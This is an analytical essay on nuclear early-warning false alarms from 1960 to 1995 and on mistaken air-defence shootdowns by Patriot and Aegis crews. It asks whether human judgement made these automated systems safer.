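False warnings have come closer than any experiment can to convincing a crew that nuclear missiles are on their way. The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980 are well documented in memos from the same weeks, a Senate inquiry, and audits by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. The radar in Greenland that picked up the Moon in 1960, the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 are much less well documented, and much of what people say about them comes from memory.

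Most alarms went no further than the duty officers. Hart and Goldwater counted 69 conferences over possible threats to North America in the first half of 1980, nearly as many as in the whole of 1979. The 2,159 routine conferences in those six months exceeded the previous year's total. Some alarms came from real missiles. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo to President Carter, Secretary of Defense Brown (1980) put Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the tracks pointed in harmless directions.

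Only four alarms in that year and a half led to a threat assessment conference, the stage at which senior officers join. A falling rocket body caused one, and Soviet training launches caused another. The other two came from NORAD's own equipment.

Officers did not always follow the rules, as in the rocket body alarm of 3 October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979), military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Colonel Odom wrote that the duty officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon should technically have started a more urgent conference that included Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered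 doing so but held off. They were right, but if the missile had been real, waiting would have used up some of the few minutes those men had left.

### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

In October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the Moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a secret official history, adds only that people soon realized the warning was false.

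A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. An echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away returns in less than 0.03 seconds, while one from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If it matches each echo to the latest pulse, it will place the Moon at the distance of a missile. The radar detected a real object, but its designers had not allowed for one so far away.

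In the best-known account, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack on the United States that day very unlikely. This is an example of a person using information that the machine did not have. But this retold anecdote does not establish how long the check took or how much it influenced the decision. The alarm does not seem to have sent any nuclear forces into the air.

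### A test that looked like an attack, November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD had been testing software on 427M, the computer system that also ran its live warnings, and a simulated attack from the test had appeared on the live display.

*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the familiar account that a technician caused the false alarm by mistakenly loading a training tape. The National Security Archive calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion. NORAD's commander did not know whether a person, the computer or both were at fault, and he later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

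The system automatically sent the warning to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Brown described what happened next in a report for Carter, which Odom (1979) passed to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed things that could not have occurred in a real mass attack. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200.

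The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way at eight minutes after the test data appeared. The two figures may have different starting points. Both would be slow on Blair's timeline, in which officers start notifying the President four minutes after a launch.

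Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war also took off, without him aboard. Accounts conflict on what the nuclear forces did. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles were on full alert, and Wright writes that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered any increase in nuclear alert. Brown had good reason to reassure the President, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, so his version deserves more weight.

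NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system. Its briefers told Senator Hart that they had recommended a separate test computer, but the request had failed for lack of funds. The Air Force built an off-site test facility after the false alarm. Brown assured Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made another such incident impossible, but the next false warning came from a different part of the system.

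### Twos among the zeros, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a failing chip in the communications multiplexer, the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages, replaced some of the zeros with twos.

The simulated attack of 1979 entered the system before NORAD's display, while the twos entered after it. As a result, different people saw the false data:

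| | Data direct from satellites and coastal radars | NORAD's own display | NORAD's messages at other command posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | No attack | Mass attack | Mass attack |
| June 1980 | No attack | No attack | Random numbers of missiles |

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. The duty controller at SAC still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

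Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two reasons depended on the fault being erratic. If it had sent every post the same plausible attack, the lack of sensor detections would have been the only evidence against it. The test data of 1979 came much closer to this, because the people who wrote the simulation wanted it to look like an attack.

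The controller at SAC had little choice about having the engines started, because his instructions were to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of an attack. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) describes this as a separate SAC procedure that ran alongside the conferences, so that the command could protect its forces even when the data were ambiguous. NORAD's commander had the authority to dismiss the warning.

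The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also triggered preparations in case of an attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), the President's command aircraft had taxied into position for take-off before an officer told the crew to hold.

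The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) traced three incidents to the same multiplexer. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and the crews took no action. The 3 June incident lasted about 30 minutes. Programmers then installed a software change to catch the error if it returned.

On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false messages went out again. The new software did not immediately identify them, and some SAC crews started their engines a second time. The duty officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment conference, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written the same day. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists the alarm as a threat assessment conference, but the Senate inquiry's account matches the memo's.

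Investigators blamed a 46-cent computer chip. In July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin.

*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), testimony by the head of GAO, put the cost of the repairs at more than $16 million, which covered the test facility and procedures as well as the chip. GAO's 1981 report attributed $16 million to the off-site test facility, which addressed the 1979 failure, so almost none of the money can have been spent on the chip.

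The repairs for the June failure added more automatic checks and changed what people could see and decide. New software checked that each message matched what NORAD had put in, and line checks no longer used the format of an attack warning. NORAD's crew got the display it had lacked, and its commander now had to release every warning, a step that had previously run without human approval. Under most conditions, SAC's controller had instructions to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

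False reports continued, and Bowsher testified in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts still processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same information. The Air Force had known about the differences since 1980 and had resolved about half of them.

### The call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, a former White House official who later became Secretary of Defense, recounted the most famous story from these alarms in a 1996 memoir, as Brzezinski had told it to him. Odom woke Brzezinski by telephone at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the President, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

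Most versions, including the one from Inter Press Service, date the calls to Brzezinski to November 1979. Kimball (2019) tells the story in almost the same words but dates it to 3 June 1980. The documents fit June better. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while UPI (2019) puts the November alarm at 3 a.m. at NORAD in Colorado, which would be 5 a.m. in Washington. The June alarm was also caused by a chip that turned zeros into twos, which could easily produce the figure of 2,200 missiles, though not 250. Finally, in Gates's account, Brzezinski asked whether SAC was launching its planes, which makes more sense in June, when SAC's crews were starting their engines.

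Another event may have influenced the story. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes the call that Odom himself received about the supposed missile off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Brzezinski could have merged two or three alarms when he recalled them years later. None of the memos described here records three calls from Odom to Brzezinski in one night.

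If the story of the call to Brzezinski is broadly true, it is poor evidence that people are a safeguard against false warnings. Duty officers who could compare displays doubted the attack within minutes. Brzezinski, who had only been told over the telephone how many missiles were reported, prepared to recommend retaliation and changed his mind when he heard what the sensors showed.

### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

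Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites, south of Moscow. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites had misidentified as the heat of rocket motors.

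In interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed, Petrov gave several reasons for reporting a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the new system. A support team with other data had seen no missiles, although his instructions were to go by the computer. He made his report within minutes but said he had been far from certain. Ground radars could confirm that he was right only later, when real missiles would have come into view.

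His argument about the number of missiles was sensible but not conclusive, because it would also have led him to dismiss an accidental launch or a small attack aimed at the Soviet leaders. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet planners developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike, largely because they feared an attack that would destroy their leadership.

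Much of the story rests on Petrov's own testimony. A retired Soviet general made the incident public in the 1990s and confirmed the false alarm and Petrov's part in it, but he could not confirm what Petrov had been thinking. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log that night, so he left no notes from the time. In later interviews he explained his decision by both reasoning and a gut feeling, but by then he knew he had been right. The Soviet military never published an inquiry like the Senate's against which to check the timings or other officers' actions.

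The popular belief that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes that his superiors would have retaliated if he had reported a real attack. He had the authority to judge the satellite report and pass on his assessment, but he could not order a launch. Before retaliating, his superiors would have had to believe in an attack by five missiles and not doubt it when the radars detected nothing. They might have been more willing to believe it than usual. National Security Archive (2018) published documents showing that from 1981 the KGB's main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and that some Soviet leaders feared one in 1983. Even so, any account of what they would have done is a guess.

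Petrov's case is still stronger evidence for human judgement than the 1979 and 1980 cases. He rejected the computer's conclusion before a second kind of sensor could contradict it, and by his own account this went against his instructions. If he had followed a rule to report whatever the computer rated as reliable, he would have passed the false alarm up the chain of command.

### A real rocket, 1995

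On 25 January 1995, a Russian warning radar detected a research rocket that scientists had launched from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket was bigger than those they had launched before, and early in its flight it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile could have been the start of an attack, intended to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

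The radar was working correctly and detected a real rocket, much like the imaginary research rocket that a warning program forced into the wrong category. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. People in the warning chain were supposed to supply this context, which the radar lacked, but they did not pass it on.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the Russians saw that the rocket was moving away from their territory, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin and his senior commanders could order retaliation, while the radar crew could only report what it had detected. Apart from the use of the briefcase, there is no firm public evidence of what Russian nuclear forces did.

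Accounts of how seriously Yeltsin took the alarm rely heavily on his own statement and officials' later recollections. Sceptics suspect he exaggerated. If his account is right, this alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the American ones, even though only one rocket was in the air.

### Did people save the system?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that in the American alarms, the electronic part of the system had produced false information and the human part had corrected it. Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

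All of these warnings were false, so a crew that rejected every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record. The record is therefore some evidence of how people handle false alarms, but not of how often they would dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater saw part of this problem when they asked whether the controllers of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of stray and erroneous data. They asked because there had been some confusion even after everyone knew the data were false.

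The sensors were also a major reason the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 were recognized as false. The satellites and radars correctly showed no attack, and they had direct lines to the other command posts. A program that accepted a NORAD warning only if the direct data also showed an attack would have rejected the false warnings both times. People were therefore more accurate than NORAD's faulty output, but no more accurate than the sensors.

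The designers had not written that rule, however. In June, officers at several posts dealt with a fault that nobody had anticipated by comparing displays and using the telephone, and the formal instruction to compare the data came afterwards. This modestly supports the idea that people and machines together are more robust than machines alone, since people managed the problem until engineers and commanders could correct it.

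People also caused or spread some of the errors. Officials refused to fund a separate test computer. Designers gave a routine line check the format of an attack warning, and NORAD's engineers reproduced the fault on a system that was still connected to SAC. The conference meant to end the alarm of 3 June led to an aircraft taking off. In 1995, officials failed to pass on a letter. Counting only the rejections of false warnings overstates how well people performed, because people also helped to create some of those warnings.

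The cases also do not show that more automation made crews less able to judge. Crews in 1979 and 1980 still understood the situation because they had a second source of data. At NORAD in June 1980, they lacked a display of what their own equipment was sending, which was a problem of design, not skill or attention. Petrov had the most discretion despite having the least information. The cases are more useful as evidence about authority, since SAC's controller had to react to any indication of attack, even one he had good reason to doubt.

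### How close to war?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Starting the bombers' engines protected the aircraft, and sending them on a mission would have required many more steps by senior leaders. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy relies on their inquiry to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated. He adds that the United States requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack and could wait out an attack before responding.

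Some government officials shared the critics' concern about false warnings. GAO's 1981 report stated that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and Bowsher told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

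Critics point to what could have happened under slightly different conditions. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the NORAD alarms, argued that officers might have been more nervous if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or if relations had been worse. Wright makes the same point and notes that tensions were fairly low in November 1979, shortly before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

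Brown's figures allow a rough estimate of the first risk. If 55 test launches were spread evenly over a year, the chance that one would begin during a 30-minute false alarm would be about 1 in 320. That is small for a single alarm, and most test launches do not head for North America. But launches are not spread evenly. A superpower confrontation might lead to more missile exercises and make officers more anxious, so a test launch during a false alarm would be both most likely and most dangerous then.

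The other side's reaction is a separate risk. Reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and raise their own, causing a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could not assure them that this would not happen, but hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had sent a complaint in November 1979, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, which stressed reports that neither Carter nor Brown had known about the alarm. Americans could regard this as a sign that the system had contained the error at a low level, but to Brezhnev it suggested that American forces could go on alert without their political leaders knowing.

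None of Marsh's six threat assessment conferences led to a missile attack conference, but with so few cases, that record is consistent with a chance of up to about 39% that any one of them would. The 147 conferences over possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 give a much lower limit of about 2%, but most of those were easy cases. Neither figure estimates the risk of war, which would have required several more decisions, and neither applies to a crisis.

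The inquiries' findings about the actual events favour the official view. Crews quickly doubted the warnings, for good reasons, and in the American cases the President never had to consider a launch. The critics are right that this depended on conditions that might not hold in another alarm, above all working sensors that the fault had not affected. Huessy's two-sensor rule is also less firm than he suggests, since according to Blair one kind of sensor could be enough in a crisis.

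Officials disagreed about whether to let outsiders examine the warning system's problems. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski in June 1980 to set up an outside commission, because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". Another White House memo, also from the Office of the Historian, opposed an outside study of NORAD and warned that it could lead to "debates we cannot win". Odom also wanted the United States to be able to survive an attack and respond when it chose, instead of within the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide. This would have reduced the harm from a false alarm without making the crews or the computers any better at recognising one.

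## Investigations of mistaken air-defence shootdowns

Nobody can check how well a nuclear warning crew would judge a real attack. Air-defence crews do similar work, and the main difference is that they can fire. In both jobs, radars track an object, software assigns it to a category, and a few people have seconds or minutes to decide whether the category is right. When an air-defence crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, wreckage and recorded data remain, and governments investigate.

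The American Patriot system is especially relevant because part of its design came from nuclear defence. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer from the manufacturer telling him that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a U.S. system for intercepting nuclear missiles that was briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted very high risks, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes among many friendly aircraft.

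Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator to authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles move too fast for people to control every step of an interception, and crews switched to automatic against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it stopped questioning the automatic mode.

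### A Tornado on its way home

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

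The software had classified the Tornado largely by its flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The investigators thought the Army should have based the criteria on the threat from Iraq. They also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

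It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The ministry's summary puts the time they had to decide at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew might have had time for a radio call in a minute, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the screen and react.

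The crew would have had difficulty calling their headquarters anyway. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. They also lacked the codes for one IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Their equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 worked, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some such faults did not show in the cockpit. The airmen had procedures for flying without IFF, but did not know that theirs was faulty.

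The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. The board counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. If IFF had failed on only 1 friendly flight in 100, a hypothetical rate, 40 friendly aircraft would still have failed to reply for every missile engaged, so the lack of a reply would have been weak evidence of an enemy. Identification therefore had to depend on the flight path, and the criteria for judging it were too loose.

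The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their practice focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraqi weapons or recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Most of them, such as the broad criteria, the missing codes and the planned flight routes, were in place before the Tornado appeared on the screen.

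### A missile that did not exist

After this loss, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) dates the shootdown to 2 April. A Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile, but there was none, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, detected a U.S. Navy F/A-18 where the missile should have been, and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan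 White.

Commanders had added a human check, and the system waited for a person to act. The director had the formal authority to hold fire, but he launched a missile by accident when he gave an order that he intended as "prepare" and the system executed as "fire." Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

False tracks seem to have been a wider problem in that war. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, hypothesised that batteries placed close together picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets, according to MIT Technology Review. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes Riggs, a television reporter with a Patriot battery, who described operators looking at supposed ballistic missiles and wondering whether they were computer errors. At least some crews, then, did not trust the system blindly. The same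 report describes an American F-16 pilot whose equipment warned him that a radar was targeting him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery.

More than 20 months after White's death, Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* the military's conclusion that Patriot operators had shot down his F/A-18 after mistaking it for a missile. Hawley is less critical of the operators. He has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18, because they fired at what the system had classified as a ballistic missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the evidence the board found sufficient had not seemed sufficient during the engagement.

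### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the 2003 war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, which gives the often-quoted figure of 18%. That is the share of targets that turned out to be friendly, and it is a poor measure of how often Patriot and its crews made mistakes, because most of their decisions were decisions not to fire. The same two losses look very different beside other totals from the Defense Science Board:

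| Two mistaken shootdowns as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | About 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |
| Occasions on which a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft | Millions | Less than 0.0002% |

The 18% also depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had needed to intercept 90 missiles instead of nine and had made the same two mistakes, the figure would have been about 2%. Even if the 11 engagements were a fair sample of some stable rate, there are so few of them that the rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 52%. The count also leaves out correct decisions to hold fire. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a military spokesperson who said that Patriot units did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

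The board pointed out that with so many observations, even a very improbable failure could be expected to kill someone, so the small percentages are not reassuring. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. These figures do not show whether automation made the crews better or worse, because no comparable force fought the same war using manual control.

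### When a crew makes the system automatic

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of Army air defence, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the investigations, interviewing people and watching crews train.

The team traced the causes of the shootdowns to long before 2003. Patriot's designers had left operators with the leftover duties Bainbridge described, without working out what those duties were or whether people could do them. Tests had repeatedly shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. After the 1991 war, the Army reduced crews' training and experience. Instructors drilled crews in fixed procedures, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions.

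Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The operator can veto the system's decision but does not know enough to have a reason to, so the decision stands. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of automation bias, add that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. In those incidents, requiring an operator to approve the engagement (a human in the loop) gave no more protection than letting one veto it (a human on the loop).

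This supports the proposition that automation can reduce operators' practical authority. But if poor training is what makes a system automatic in practice, better training might give the same operators real control over the same software. Hawley doubts this. He writes that he no longer knows what adequate training for this job would be, and that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system may be too much to ask. He calls the present arrangement a "dangerous middle ground" because the machine is not reliable enough to work alone and people are not good at catching its mistakes.

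He still thinks air defence needs automation, and he also counts too little trust in the machine as an error. He criticises the Army for using a mode designed for nuclear missile defence in a place where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

Hawley had written much of this in 1992, in a paper that remained unpublished until 2005. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Because Hawley wrote the warning 11 years before the shootdowns, it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. But this evidence comes to us through Hawley, and if Patriot had made no mistakes in 2003, few people would have gone looking for an old paper predicting them. He admits that his field can predict what kinds of mistakes people will make, but not when or how many. His team had no expert crews to compare with the ordinary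 ones, so it could not measure how much of the problem was due to training.

### The reforms and how they performed

The first reform after the F/A-18 loss came from the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units. It forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can ask for permission and get an answer. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

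Engineers also replaced the launcher standby arrangement. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Making a launcher ready no longer counts as agreeing to fire, which removes the ambiguity that led to White's death, but an operator can still consent to an engagement based on a wrong classification.

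The Army then tried moving the decision from the two people in each battery's control van to a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters. The centre would have a better view of the surrounding aircraft, much like the combat information centre on a Navy ship. For this to work, the extra information had to improve decisions without taking up the time available to make them.

Training was harder to change. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) distinguish routine expertise, which is enough when everything works, from the adaptive expertise that crews need when the automation is wrong. They define positive human control as a decision to fire based on conscious reasoning. By that definition, a crew that agrees to fire because the screen shows a missile has not exercised positive control.

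Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team also ran a demonstration course for soldiers from a working Patriot unit, with expert instructors and repeated practice on specific skills. He reports good results but gives no figures, and his team was judging its own course. The Army let units buy the equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving people between jobs before they had the several years they needed to become competent.

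After a training period in 2005 and 2006, the Army field-tested new Patriot software to see whether the changes worked. According to Hawley, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links. The test was a poor trial of the new coordination centre because the unit had completed its training sessions without reaching the required standard. It did show that better software and a new command post could not make up for the unit's failure to meet that standard.

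The Army's own evaluators later concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army's standard provided. A few years later the Pentagon's director of testing, Michael Gilmore, reached much the same conclusion about the next test. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. These results are the best available evidence on the reforms, and they suggest that the Army improved the controls more than the crews' performance. They do not show how often such incidents happen in combat, because testers set out to create difficult situations.

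### USS *Vincennes*: the data were right

The opposite failure had happened 15 years earlier, in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during the Iran-Iraq War and killed nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

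The crew of the *Vincennes* were under great pressure. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before. One argument for keeping people in the chain is that they have information the machine lacks, such as whether an attack is likely. On the *Vincennes*, that information made an attack seem likely, and it seems to have overridden what the instruments recorded. Officers unaware of the warnings might have read the altitude correctly.

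This is a serious counterexample to the claim that people make automated systems more robust, because the crew introduced an error that the machine had not made. A defender of that claim could reply that correct data are of little use if the display makes them hard to follow in a battle, and that better design might have saved the airliner. That may be true, but it is an argument for improving the machine and does not show that the crew's judgement was a safeguard in this case.

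### Two services with similar machines

The two systems can do much the same things, including firing without human action unless an operator intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and the Navy used them:

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement, the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by sailors |
| Identifying a track | Mostly the software | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even when the software is in an automatic mode |
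| Training | Fixed drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment fails, and continual practice |
| Best-known mistake | Crews acted on the system's false reports in 2003 | A crew contradicted the system's correct data in 1988 |

The comparison suggests that an organisation can influence how its crews err. The Army taught its crews to trust the automated system, and they followed it when it was wrong. The Navy relied more on human judgement, which failed on the *Vincennes*. The technology was so similar that it does not explain the services' different habits.

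The evidence does not show which approach is safer, because it covers only three shootdowns in two wars and includes no count of how often either service got a difficult case right. The documents also come from different dates. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote appeared in 1991, after the *Vincennes* disaster. It warned about faulty IFF, but still instructed sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if it did not reply correctly and time was short. A crew that followed this rule could have shot down a Tornado with a broken transponder, even if they were sceptical of their equipment.

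### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Another Aegis ship made a mistake that looks more like the Army's. On the night of 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

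The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at the group that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing intermittently. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

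Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people on the ship thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The crew's displays marked the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". After the first missile, someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who had the authority to halt the engagement, gave no order to cease fire. The ship fired the second missile within about a minute of the first, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet.

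Investigators held the ship's captain responsible. They found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. Dekker objects that such findings may mean only that investigators know more than the crew did. That objection applies less here, because the investigators compared the decision with information the captain could have had at the time. They also acknowledged that people at several other levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy, in an official statement quoted by Janes, attributed the shootdown to too little training together, poor group cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the decision firmly enough.

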